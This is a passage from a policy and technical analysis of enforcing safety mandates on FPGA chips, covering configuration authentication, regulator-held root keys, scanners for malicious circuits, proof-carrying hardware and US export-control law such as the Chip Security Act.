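Researchers have defeated configuration protection in some FPGA families, and manufacturers cannot always patch a flaw that is part of the silicon.

Later designs are more robust. AMD's 7-series chips combined encryption with a separate authentication method, while UltraScale and later chips use AES-GCM, as AMD's *Encryption and Authentication* (2023) describes. UltraScale's RSA option also authenticates the file before decrypting it, so the decryption circuitry never handles a file from an unknown source. Designers can change keys partway through the file to limit how much data the chip decrypts with any one key, but this enlarges the file by about 15% if each key covers 1,024 blocks of data and by more than 100% if each covers only 32. Altera's chips use firmware, which lets the company fix some flaws after sale.

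Xilinx states that nobody can copy or reverse-engineer an encrypted UltraScale design, but Altera's brief includes the usual disclaimer that no product is absolutely secure. Legislators should assume the disclaimer is true. If the protection used to enforce a mandate failed, the harm could go beyond a competitor copying a design, because every affected chip could run unapproved circuits for the rest of its working life.

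The NSA's guidance is the most detailed official advice on the subject. It ranks systems by how much harm their failure would do, and its 2024 report covers the lowest of three levels. One of the threats it considers is an adversary who swaps the configuration file in a machine already in use. The main recommendations are to:

- authenticate the file at every load, preferably with a public-key signature, because the chip then has no secret to protect
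- disable the test ports in finished products, using permanent fuses where the chip has them
- apply the same authentication to partial reconfiguration and remote updates, which often have weaker protection
- generate and store the keys in a secure device that the military programme itself controls.

For the most critical systems, the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) adds that programmes should use authentication mechanisms that the Defense Department has evaluated.

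All of this is useful to someone designing a mandate, except for the advice about keys. The NSA assumes that the programme is trustworthy and the adversary is an outsider. But under a mandate, the person who legitimately controls the machine might want to avoid the check.

### The lock serves the owner

According to Altera, the key in a chip's fuses "identifies the device owner" and permanently turns on authentication. The chip has no other way to identify an owner, so whoever first writes a key to a blank chip decides which circuits it will accept from then on.

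To protect its customers, a company that makes DNA synthesizers could write its own key into the chip before shipping and sign only circuits that contain the mandated check. A laboratory that bought the machine could not then load a different file into the original chip. This would be an improvement on an unlocked chip if the company intended to comply with the law.

Encrypting and signing the configuration would not stop a laboratory from replacing the chip with a blank one and writing its own key. Nor would it stop a manufacturer from omitting the check, since the manufacturer could sign a file without the check (0x8080) as easily as one with it (0x8000). The signature shows who approved the file, but someone would still have to examine what the circuit does.

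A regulator that can't control which configurations a chip loads could still get some information through attestation. The chip sends an outside computer a signed statement of its identity, its security settings and the configuration it is running. Altera supports attestation on the Agilex 5, 7 and 9 and on some Agilex 3 chips. A regulator could require a synthesizer's chip to send these statements regularly, and investigate any machine that stopped sending them. But the machine would need a network connection, and the regulator would need to know that the machine existed.

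### If a regulator held the root key

For a mandate to bind owners, each chip would have to leave the factory with a root key that its owner could not replace. The vendor or a regulator would hold the matching private key, and the chip would load only configuration files signed with that key, directly or through other keys.

The root key would have to be a public key. With a shared secret, every chip would contain the key used to approve files for all the others, and anyone who extracted it from one chip could defeat the whole scheme. This rules out families that offer only shared-secret authentication, such as the 7-series and PolarFire.

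Installing the key would be straightforward, since a factory could write the same hash into every chip or make it part of the masks. The vendor would need permission to sign its own test files, because it has to load circuits into each chip to find manufacturing faults.

The regulator would not have to sign every file itself. With a chain of keys like the Stratix 10's, it could hold the root key and authorise a national agency, which could authorise a manufacturer, which could authorise a design team. This would use all three of the chain's intermediate keys. Engineers would then not have to apply for approval each time they tried a new version, but each company with a signing key could approve whatever it liked until someone caught it.

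Each signature would also have to be limited to a particular use, because 0x8080 is lawful in some machines and not in others. If every chip trusted the same root, a file properly signed by the regulator for a washing machine would also load in a machine that needs the approval signal. The regulator could tie each approval to an individual chip. AMD already gives every UltraScale chip a unique 96-bit number, which a redesigned loading circuit could compare with a number in the signed file. The regulator would then need a register of which chip was in which machine, and would depend on manufacturers to keep it accurate.

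Owners would still want the chip to check for their own signature, because otherwise anyone with an approved file could load it into their machines. The Stratix 10 has a fuse that makes the chip accept Altera's firmware only if the owner has also signed it. A mandate could similarly require both the owner and the regulator to sign the configuration file, so that neither could load a circuit alone.

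### Revocation and leaked keys

Revocation works today because owners who find a dangerous fault in an old design want to install the cancellation. If a regulator cancelled an approval, the owner might prefer to keep the old circuit, and a machine without a network connection would never receive the cancellation. Approvals that expired would solve this, but the chip would need a clock its owner could not reset, or a counter only the regulator could refill.

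The number of cancellations is also limited. The Stratix 10 has 32 cancellation numbers for Intel's keys. If a regulator also had 32 and a chip stayed in service for 20 years, the regulator could cancel one key every seven and a half months on average. That would be enough for a few national agencies but not for thousands of manufacturers, unless they shared numbers. Cancelling a shared number would also stop files from loading if they came from honest companies that used it.

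A leaked key would do far more damage than it does now. A leak at a pump manufacturer affects only that company's pumps, but if a regulator's root key leaked after vendors had sold 50 million chips, whoever had it could approve files for all of them. Nobody could replace the hash in the fuses. Vendors could reduce the risk by including several root keys and keeping the spare private keys offline in different places, but the chips would still need an instruction to stop trusting the leaked key, and some owners would not install it.

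UltraScale chips already share a secret, the family key, across a whole product line. A leak of this key would matter less than a leak of a key that controls which files may load, because the family key only disguises the owner's key during manufacturing.

Liability would also change. At present, an owner who loses the key bears the loss, and the vendor's documents warn about it. If a regulator held the key, a factory could stand idle because the signing service had failed or an official had wrongly refused a file. A manufacturer that found a security hole might have to wait for approval before repairing it. A law would need to set deadlines and specify who pays for delays and who is responsible if a signed circuit injures someone. Otherwise the regulator would have a strong incentive to approve very little, and manufacturers to leave the regulated market.

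### Adding the key to chips already sold

Some chips in circulation, such as blank UltraScale and Stratix 10 chips, have empty fuses for a public-key hash. A law could require dealers or owners to write the hash of a regulator's key into them. Honest owners might comply, but they could not then use those fuses for their own key. Chips that already contain an owner's key could not take another.

Altera could in principle require a regulator's signature on the owner's circuit without new fuses. Each configuration file for its recent chips includes firmware that Altera writes and signs, and the chip will not run any other firmware. Altera therefore already holds a permanent key, which it uses only to protect the firmware. It could release a version of the firmware that also checks for the regulator's signature.

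That version would apply only to the files that included it. Earlier firmware would remain valid until someone cancelled the key that signed it, and on the Stratix 10 the owner must sign the certificate that cancels an Intel key. This is sensible protection against a vendor's mistakes, but it means that Altera could not force the change on an unwilling owner.

Governments could at least take some old chips out of use permanently. Altera offers a decommissioning function that erases a chip's unique secrets and prevents anyone from configuring it again. A buy-back scheme could use this function to make chips worthless without physically destroying them. Governments could also require companies to decommission FPGAs before scrapping equipment, which would reduce the supply of second-hand chips.

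None of these measures would work on an iCE40, which has no circuitry for testing a signature and no firmware that Lattice could update.

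## Inspecting or proving what a configuration does

Anyone who signs a configuration file first needs a way to find out what the circuit does. Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs already inspect their customers' designs, mainly to protect their own equipment. Researchers have developed scanners that search for harmful circuits, and a scheme in which the designer supplies a proof with the file. These methods can work well for a property that engineers can define exactly, such as a loop in the wiring, but are much weaker at recognising a purpose, such as running a DNA synthesizer without permission.

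### What cloud companies check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers with FPGAs, currently under the name F2, and customers load their own circuits onto them. A customer designs and routes the circuit in AMD's Vivado, then, according to AWS, uploads a short manifest and a design checkpoint containing the routed netlist. AWS, rather than the customer, tests the design and generates the configuration file. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, AWS then encrypts and signs the file. The customer loads the circuit by quoting an identifier. The process can take hours.

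Several of the tests are clerical. AWS checks the manifest, the upload's hash, the clock settings and the version of the "shell", a circuit of AWS's own that connects the customer's part of the chip to the server. Two other rules concern the circuit itself:

- The design must not use any of 15 built-in components. The banned list includes components that would let a running circuit rewrite the chip's configuration, read its fuses or reach its test port.
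- The design must not contain a combinational loop, in which a signal returns to its starting point without passing through a flip-flop. Some of these loops switch on and off continuously and waste power.

A design that fails its timing check can still go through, but AWS warns that it may not work and is suitable only for testing.

The loop rule also blocks harmless designs. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer asked about a design that the rule had blocked. One reply said that Vivado "has no knowledge of the design" and scans for any combinatorial loop. The reply suggested adding a register to break the loop, because even a loop that the circuit should never select could become active by accident.

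Microsoft runs a similar service for its Azure cloud. Microsoft calls it "attestation", but it is a test of the design rather than a statement from the chip. According to *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)*, processing takes about 30 minutes for a 300 MB netlist and an hour for one of 1.6 GB. The service rejects any design that connects to the FPGA card's network ports. Microsoft will retire the NP-series machines in May 2027 and suggests GPU machines as replacements. AWS retired its older FPGA servers, called F1, in December 2025.

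None of these published rules concerns what the circuit is for. The arrangement would still suit a mandate on rented chips, because the cloud company has the chip, makes the final file and knows who the customer is. AWS could start testing for a mandated check without new chips. Withdrawing approval would be harder, because deleting an image prevents new loads but does not affect chips already running it.

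Inspection also conflicts with secrecy. *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* describes customers who want to encrypt their configuration files before uploading them, and cloud companies that refuse encrypted files because they cannot inspect them. AWS's tools encrypt the design checkpoint by default, but AWS must be able to decrypt it. A regulator would need the same access, and many companies would be reluctant to give their complete designs to a government office.

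### Scanners for harmful circuits

Most research on scanners concerns "power wasters", circuits that draw so much current that the chip's voltage drops. The drop can crash the chip or cause errors in another customer's circuit on it. *MaliGNNoma* (Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the downtime costs a cloud company ten times what the attack costs. Cloud companies' basic rules mainly catch the simplest power wasters, and researchers have shown that others can pass.

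Alrahis and colleagues' scanner treats the netlist as a graph and classifies it with a neural network. They trained it on 115 netlists, withholding one at a time as a test. It missed one of the 68 harmful netlists and wrongly flagged one of the 47 harmless ones. It also highlights the part of the circuit that led to the classification, which gives an engineer a place to start checking.

*Meta-Scanner*, by Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, classifies designs using by-products of making the configuration file, such as the estimated power consumption and how often blocks of data repeat. It classified 97.9% of 475 designs correctly. The scanner sorts designs into three risk levels. The cloud company would refuse the riskiest, load the safest freely, and allow at most one from the middle group on each chip, so that it would be clear which circuit to shut down if monitoring equipment detected an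 attack. The middle group is useful because a demanding but legitimate design, such as a Bitcoin miner, can look much like an attack assembled from ordinary encryption circuits.

Other scanners search the configuration file directly for Trojans, harmful circuits hidden in a useful design. Stahle-Smith (2025), in *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems*, counted how often each byte value occurred in 122 files based on an encryption circuit and a serial port. The scanner caught 97.14% of harmful files, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. That rate is probably an average over several classes, because one false alarm in such a small test set would normally produce a higher rate.

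Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues tested a larger version in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026). They made 1,383 files from 23 benchmark designs by varying the placement and routing. Their scanner combines statistics on the whole file with a neural network that examines a 4,096-byte segment. It caught 127 of 134 harmful files in the test set. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its overall score of 0.91 implies about 18 false alarms among roughly 143 harmless files, or 13%.

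A scanner's performance on unfamiliar designs matters most, because someone hiding a circuit is unlikely to copy a benchmark. *Timekeepers* (Fathy, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test. The researchers made 112 configurations from 24 basic circuits, 11 of them harmful, and trained their scanner on the signal delays in each component. The scanner classifies each component separately and flags the circuit as harmful if more than 54.8% of its components look suspicious.

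The scanner was 99.6% accurate on circuits like those in its training set. When Fathy and colleagues withheld every version of a circuit from training, average recall (the share of harmful items it recognised) fell to 76.7%. They also rebuilt 54 of the configurations on a different AMD chip, where the scanner classified only 70.3% correctly, compared with an average of 50% for guessing by coin toss.

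| Scanner | What it reads | Examples | Harmful items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alrahis and colleagues | Netlist | 115 | 98.5% | 2.1% |
| Nassar and colleagues | By-products of making the file | 475 | 97.9% of all designs classified correctly | — |
| Stahle-Smith | Configuration file | 122 | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| Stahle-Smith and colleagues | Configuration file | 1,383 | 94.8% | about 13% (implied) |
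| Fathy and colleagues | Signal delays | 112 | 99.4% for familiar circuits, 76.7% for unfamiliar ones | inconsistent |

The last entry is marked "inconsistent" because Fathy and colleagues list rates of 0.4% or less for individual tests but an average of 4.4%. Stahle-Smith and colleagues report no test on a design that was wholly absent from training, so their results may also overstate how well the scanner would work in practice.

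Speed is a smaller problem. Stahle-Smith and colleagues' scanner takes 16.4 seconds per file on a small development board, including 15 seconds to calculate statistics. They estimate that a dedicated circuit could calculate these in about 46 milliseconds, which would make it practical to scan at every load. However, they would put this circuit in the programmable part of the chip, so an owner could avoid scanning by loading a configuration that omits the circuit.

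### Why purpose is harder to recognise

A power waster has a physical effect that engineers can measure on any chip, but a missing safety check does not. Changing the motor rule from 0x8000 to 0x8080 alters one bit, so only one byte changes in a file that may contain nearly four million. A scanner that counts byte values would get nearly the same counts for both versions. Training it on more examples would not help much, because the file does not show which machine the chip will drive.

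An inspector who has an approved design can do better by checking whether the circuit in the file is equivalent to it. If the outputs depend only on the current inputs, the inspector can feed both circuits the same inputs and combine their outputs with an exclusive-OR, which gives a 1 wherever they differ. For the two motor tables,

0x8000 XOR 0x8080 = 0x0080.

The only 1 is in row 7, where the motor would run without approval.

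This comparison covers 16 rows. With 64 inputs, it would cover about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and checking a billion per second would take about 585 years. Modern solvers rule out large groups of rows at once, but no known method is fast for every circuit, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Commercial tools still routinely compare very large circuits, because two versions of a design usually share much of their internal structure. They have more trouble with certain circuits, such as two multipliers built in different ways. Flip-flops make the problem harder, since a circuit with n of them can be in up to 2^n states.

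Equivalence checking could therefore support audits of manufacturers that declare their designs. It is less useful for an undeclared circuit, because the inspector has nothing to compare it with. If the chip's file format is undocumented, the inspector would also need the vendor's help to recover the circuit.

If a chip is configured as a soft processor, an inspector could prove that it exactly matches a published RISC-V design and still not know what the machine will do, because that depends on software that may be stored in a separate memory chip. Someone could remove a mandated check from a pump's software without changing the processor's configuration file.

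The presence of a processor is not suspicious either. AWS describes a US defence research project in which the company Galois put complete experimental computer systems on rented FPGAs so that outside researchers could look for security flaws. Fathy and colleagues included a dual-core RISC-V processor among their harmless examples, and their scanner classified it correctly on the second chip, though it flagged 42.6% of the components as suspicious. A ban on soft processors would affect many legitimate products. A regulator would also have to inspect the processor's software, as it would for a microcontroller.

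### Searching a million files for ten

Even a scanner that could recognise prohibited circuits would struggle if they were rare. Suppose that a regulator scans a million configuration files, of which ten are prohibited, and that the scanner detects 99% of prohibited files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected results are:

- prohibited files flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- harmless files flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

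Only about one flagged file in a thousand is prohibited. If an engineer needed a day to examine each flagged file, the review would take about 45 working years. Scanning would be easy by comparison, since a hundred small boards could finish in two days at 16.4 seconds per file.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the flagged files to be prohibited. Demonstrating such a low rate would also be difficult, because a scanner would have to check about 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm before its developers could be 95% confident of it. The largest set of examples in the table has 1,383 files, many of them variants of the same design.

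Scanning works better when a regulator has a reason to look at particular machines. If the regulator examined 1,000 files from DNA synthesizers and ten were prohibited, the same scanner would flag, on average, 9.9 prohibited files and 9.9 harmless ones. One engineer could review the flagged files in a month. But the regulator would need to know where the synthesizers were and get the file that each one actually loads. Someone who has deliberately removed a check would probably submit a different file or none.

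### How proof-carrying hardware works

With proof-carrying hardware, the designer supplies a proof that a circuit has a stated property, and the receiver checks the proof before loading the configuration file. Drzevitzky, Platzner and Kastens (2009) introduced the idea in *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, which adapts Necula's proof-carrying code to circuits. They wanted to protect systems that load new hardware modules while running.

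In Paderborn University's *PCH Demonstrator*, a consumer decides which properties the circuit must have, and a producer builds the configuration file and the proof. Drzevitzky (2010), in a later paper also titled *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, assumes that the producer is untrusted and that the delivery is insecure. The scheme still works under these assumptions because the consumer checks the proof against the circuit that arrives.

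In the original method, the property is full equivalence to a specification:

1. The consumer writes the specification and sends it to the producer.
2. The producer designs a circuit and combines its outputs with those of the specification, using an exclusive-OR as in the motor example.
3. A solver shows that no input can make the two differ, and records each step of its reasoning as the proof.
4. The consumer recovers the circuit from the configuration file, combines it with its own copy of the specification, and checks every step.
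5. If the proof is valid, the consumer loads the file.

The proof steps use a rule called resolution, which combines two statements to produce a third, according to *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014). The proof applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction. For example, to prove that the motor never runs without approval, a producer would start by assuming that the motor is running and approval is absent. The table setting 0x8000 implies that either the motor is not running or approval is present. Since the motor is running, approval must be present, which contradicts the assumption.

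The consumer only has to check that the third statement follows from the table and that the combinations are valid. If the file contained 0x8080 instead, the third statement would be false in row 7 and the proof would fail. No other proof could succeed either, because the property would be false.

### Circuits with memory

Drzevitzky's method can handle circuits without memory, but it handles circuits with memory only for a fixed number of clock cycles. A proof covering 1,000 cycles would apply to only the first 10 microseconds of a circuit running at 100 MHz, so a fault could still appear later.

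*Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* removes this limit. IC3 is an algorithm that looks for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the circuit starts and remains true after every clock tick. Suppose that a machine can run only while a flip-flop called "armed" contains a 1, and that only an approval signal can set it. A suitable invariant is: "If armed is 1, an approval has arrived since the machine started." The checker then has to confirm three things:

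- The statement is true at the start, because "armed" is 0.
- If it is true before a clock tick, it is true afterwards, because only an approval can change "armed" from 0 to 1.
- It implies the required property, that the machine never runs before an approval arrives.

These three checks apply however long the circuit runs. Finding an invariant for a complicated circuit may take a long search, but the consumer does not have to repeat it.

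### What proofs cost

The main practical attraction of proof-carrying hardware is that the supplier of a configuration produces the proof and the recipient only has to check it. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* reports experiments in which checking a proof was significantly faster than producing it. Checking can still take a long time, because it depends on the length of the proof, and for some simple true statements even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

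Paderborn University's *PCH Demonstrator* is a working demonstration that uses a fairly small circuit. An application filters a stream of images on an FPGA. While running, the application can request a new filter by sending an exact specification. The FPGA loads the filter into an overlay, a virtual FPGA built from the look-up tables of the real one.

An overlay's developers know its file format, so they can write a checker that recovers the circuit from the file, which is harder on commercial chips with undocumented formats. But an overlay may need dozens of physical lookup tables for each virtual one, which would be too expensive for many products. The demonstration used an image filter, which is much simpler than a controller with its own processor, so it does not show how much work proofs would take for typical commercial designs. AI tools could reduce the work of producing proofs, as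 they have for software, but would not shorten the consumer's check unless they also produced shorter proofs.

### What a proof can guarantee

Full equivalence would be an awkward requirement for a mandate, because the regulator would need an exact specification of every product. Requiring proof of one property, such as "the motor never runs without approval", would be simpler and would leave the rest of the design to the manufacturer. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* mentions a framework by Love and colleagues that supports more general properties. The framework uses the Coq proof assistant to produce proofs for circuits written in a subset of Verilog.

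A proof about Verilog text may not apply to the configuration file, because a faulty or compromised toolchain could change the circuit while converting one to the other. *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan* (Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, 2019) addresses a Trojan hidden in a look-up table, which a check of the source text could miss. For a mandate, the safest proof would be about the circuit that the checker recovers from the final file.

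| Property | Can a proof establish it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit matches its specification | Yes | The specification may be wrong or incomplete |
| The motor output is never 1 unless the approval input is 1 | Yes | The approval input may not come from a real check |
| Two regions of the chip exchange no signals | Yes, if the checker knows the wiring | One region may disturb the other electrically |
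| A soft processor follows its instruction set | Yes, with considerable effort | The software may omit the check |
| The circuit will never serve a harmful purpose | No | "Harmful purpose" has no formal definition |

The regulator could reduce the problem with the approval input by specifying that the circuit must verify a signed permit itself, instead of relying on a wire that is supposed to carry the result. This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contract. A proof of this specification would cover both the signature test and the motor rule. It could not show that the motor was connected to this chip rather than another, so a physical inspection would still be necessary.

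### Who has to run the checker

In Paderborn's scheme, consumers run the checker voluntarily because it protects them. Under a mandate, the regulator would write the property and the manufacturer would probably build the proof, but the machine's owner might prefer a circuit without a proof. An ordinary FPGA would load that circuit, so the scheme can enforce a rule only if the chip refuses every file that has not passed the checker.

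One way to ensure this is to build the checker into the chip's fixed loading circuitry. The Metamath checker's 300 lines suggest that checking logical steps can be simple, but an FPGA would also have to recover the circuit from the configuration file and have room for the proof. Altera's larger chips already have a security processor whose firmware might do some of this work. A small iCE40 has no comparable processor, and adding one could cost more than the rest of the chip. The chip would also need a specification of the property to be proved, and that property depends on the machine.

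Running the checker on a regulator's server would be cheaper. The server would sign each file that passed, and the chip would only have to test the signature. This would replace much of the human review with an automatic check, and nobody could get a circuit approved without proving the required property. But some honest designers would be unable to produce a proof, and the regulator would have to reject their designs or review them by hand.

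Cloud companies could adopt the server-based approach on existing FPGAs, because they control the chips and already generate the configuration files. A chip in private hands would also need the regulator's permanent root key.

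## Laws that already cover programmable devices

Several existing laws cover programmable chips or the machines that contain them, though no government puts its own permanent key in every such chip. Most of these laws either limit who may buy a chip or set conditions that a manufacturer must meet before selling a product. American radio rules come closest to a mandatory check, because they require manufacturers to prevent some devices from loading unapproved software.

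### How American export law classifies the chips

The Commerce Control List sets out which commercial products may need a licence before they leave the United States. Each entry has a code, and the need for a licence depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy, gives the following tests as of 12 August 2026:

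| Entry | Programmable chips it covers | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001.a.7 | More than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or transceivers with a combined one-way rate of at least 500 Gb/s | Connections |
| 3A001.a.2 | Rated for use above 125 °C, below −55 °C or across that whole range, except chips designed for civilian cars and trains | Durability |
| 3A991.d | Between 200 and 700 digital inputs and outputs | Connections |
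| 3A991.p | At least 8 trillion operations per second, or 150 GB/s of data to and from other chips | Speed |
| 3A090 | AI performance above certain thresholds | Arithmetic |
| 3A611.f | Any chip programmed for certain military products | The circuit it holds |

The main entry, 3A001.a.7, names both FPGAs and CPLDs. Transceivers are the circuits that send and receive data at high speed, and a chip's combined rate is the peak rate of one transceiver multiplied by the number of transceivers. Sixteen transceivers at 32 Gb/s have a combined rate of 512 Gb/s, which would put a chip over the limit, but fifteen have a combined rate of 480 Gb/s, which would not.

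Neither test in this entry measures how much logic the chip has. According to a copy at cr.yp.to, the 2001 version did, and it covered any chip with more than 30,000 equivalent gates, a gate delay under 0.4 nanoseconds or a switching frequency above 133 MHz. Ordinary chips passed those limits long ago. The small SERV processor, for example, runs at 367 MHz on a mid-range FPGA.

Exporters can use licence exceptions to send chips under the stricter entry to many countries, but not to China or Russia. The looser entry, 3A991, applies only for anti-terrorism reasons, so on its own it requires a licence for very few destinations.

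The cheapest chips have too few pins to meet even the threshold in entry 3A991.d. The Artix-7 35T has up to 250 inputs and outputs, which is enough, but the Lattice UP5K has only 39. American products not listed in any entry are called EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted. Yet a UP5K has room for a soft processor that could run a machine. Export law was designed to keep high-performance electronics from foreign militaries, so its thresholds would be a poor guide to which chips a safety mandate should cover.

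### The AI thresholds and a real FPGA

Entry 3A090 is the one that restricts advanced AI chips. A note to it lists field-programmable logic devices alongside GPUs and ASICs, so an FPGA that is fast enough needs a licence like any other AI chip. The entry measures speed as "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation.

The official formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as datasheets usually do. If a chip supports several number formats, the formula uses the highest result.

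AMD's V80, the FPGA board that He and colleagues used to run language models, performs 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 25 × 8 = 200. Its 16-bit rate of 5.3 trillion gives a TPP of about 85, but the higher figure is the one that counts. The Nvidia A100 has a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. The lowest threshold is 1,600, and it applies only if the chip also has a high TPP for its area. The A100 is over the top threshold, while the V80's TPP is an eighth of the lowest. The V80 probably falls under 3A001.a.7 instead, because its four 200 Gb/s network ports carry 800 Gb/s in total.

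Applying this formula to an FPGA takes some judgement, because the arithmetic the chip can do depends on the circuit someone loads. The entry requires the theoretical maximum, which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. That works reasonably well for built-in multipliers, even when a designer fits two 4-bit products into one multiplier, since twice the operations at half the bit length gives the same TPP. But designers can also build multipliers from look-up tables, and an advertised figure may leave those out.

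The larger problem is that the TPP formula counts only multiplications and additions. The stored answers in the design by He and colleagues add nothing to TPP, so an A100 has 25 times the TPP of a V80, even though the V80 kept pace with it on a small model. A regulator who relied on TPP alone would miss some capable FPGA boards.

The list does control high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to build such boards themselves. The control does not apply to memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing.

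A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from 3A090 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This distinction is hard to apply to FPGAs, since the same part might go into a server, a telephone base station or a medical scanner.

Another entry deals more directly with chips that can change function. It covers chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones at high speed and then store or process them. In December 2020, a correction in the Federal Register (2020) extended the wording from chips that "perform" these tasks to those that "perform or are programmable to perform" them, so an owner can no longer avoid the entry by leaving out the relevant circuit. The same wording would be too broad for a mandate on machine controllers, because almost any FPGA can be programmed to run a motor.

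### When loading a circuit changes the law

Under 3A611.f, an FPGA's classification depends on the circuit programmed into it. A blank FPGA falls under 3A001.a.7 if it is large enough. Programming it for a military product that the Commerce Department regulates moves it to 3A611.f, and programming it for a weapon or other product on the US Munitions List moves it to that list, which the State Department administers.

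American law therefore already accepts that a configuration can change a chip's legal status, and a mandate would need to assume the same. But the exporter has to declare what the circuit is for, and nothing in the chip checks the declaration. A customs officer who tested an SRAM-based FPGA on its own would find it blank. The law partly addresses this problem by controlling military software and technical data as well as hardware.

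### What chip plants must assume

Under most of these rules, the exporter classifies the product. For advanced chips, the Commerce Department has shifted some of that responsibility to the foundries that make them and the companies that package them. These companies must presume that a chip made with 16/14 nm technology or better is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090, unless they have specific grounds to conclude otherwise.

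One such ground is a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that the US government has approved or authorised. Until the end of 2026, authorised designers include companies based in Taiwan and many allied countries, if they have no parent company in China and agree to supply certain information. After that, a company must also have applied for approval, and its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application.

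A foundry can instead overcome the presumption if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and either the foundry or an approved packaging company packages it outside China and other embargoed countries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The foundry may estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. For example, a 250 mm² chip made with a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre would have an estimated 25 billion, which is below the 30 billion limit.

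This affects Chinese FPGA companies that want to use Taiwanese foundries for their newest products, but it does not affect Gowin's 22 nm chips or Anlogic's 55 nm ones. The method is useful for a mandate because officials can check a physical property of the chip at the factory without knowing what its owner will load. They could check for a signature test in the same way, but not for the motor rule.

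In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict remote use of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The new rule requires licences to send such chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), it takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, and applies to data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. The rule regulates a service by controlling sales of the hardware, and a mandate might cover rented FPGAs in the same way.

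### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would be the first American law to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. It is meant to detect smuggling and would not require chips to check programs before running them.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

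By early December the Chip Security Act was still not law. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act may well be another, but that will not be certain until the text of the defence bill is final.

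Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The options include on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that it still has its chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and user.

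The Act does not name FPGAs, but it covers products classified under 3A090 and related entries. The note in 3A090 therefore brings in any FPGA that meets the AI thresholds, if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The 2025 version, in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also relied on 3A090 and related entries. The June text adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". An official might argue that a V80 qualifies, because AMD sells it for data centres and it can run a language model. That argument looks weak, because the V80's TPP is an eighth of the lowest threshold. A chip that controls a DNA synthesizer would be outside the Act.

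The Act also falls short of a mandated check in other ways. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not apply to chips inside the United States or to a foundry that only manufactures someone else's design. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

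Critics disagree about whether the Act is too demanding or too weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about audits is sound and would apply equally to inspections of machines under a mandate.

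Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with verification before the chip could connect. The bill would be much closer to the permits in *Provably safe systems* but, as described, would not cover FPGAs.

### American chips in Russian weapons

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested export controls on small chips more severely than any other recent case. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, the United States began requiring licences for many electronics exports to Russia, including chips in the loosely controlled 3A991 category. It later extended the requirement to many EAR99 chips, which it identified by customs code.

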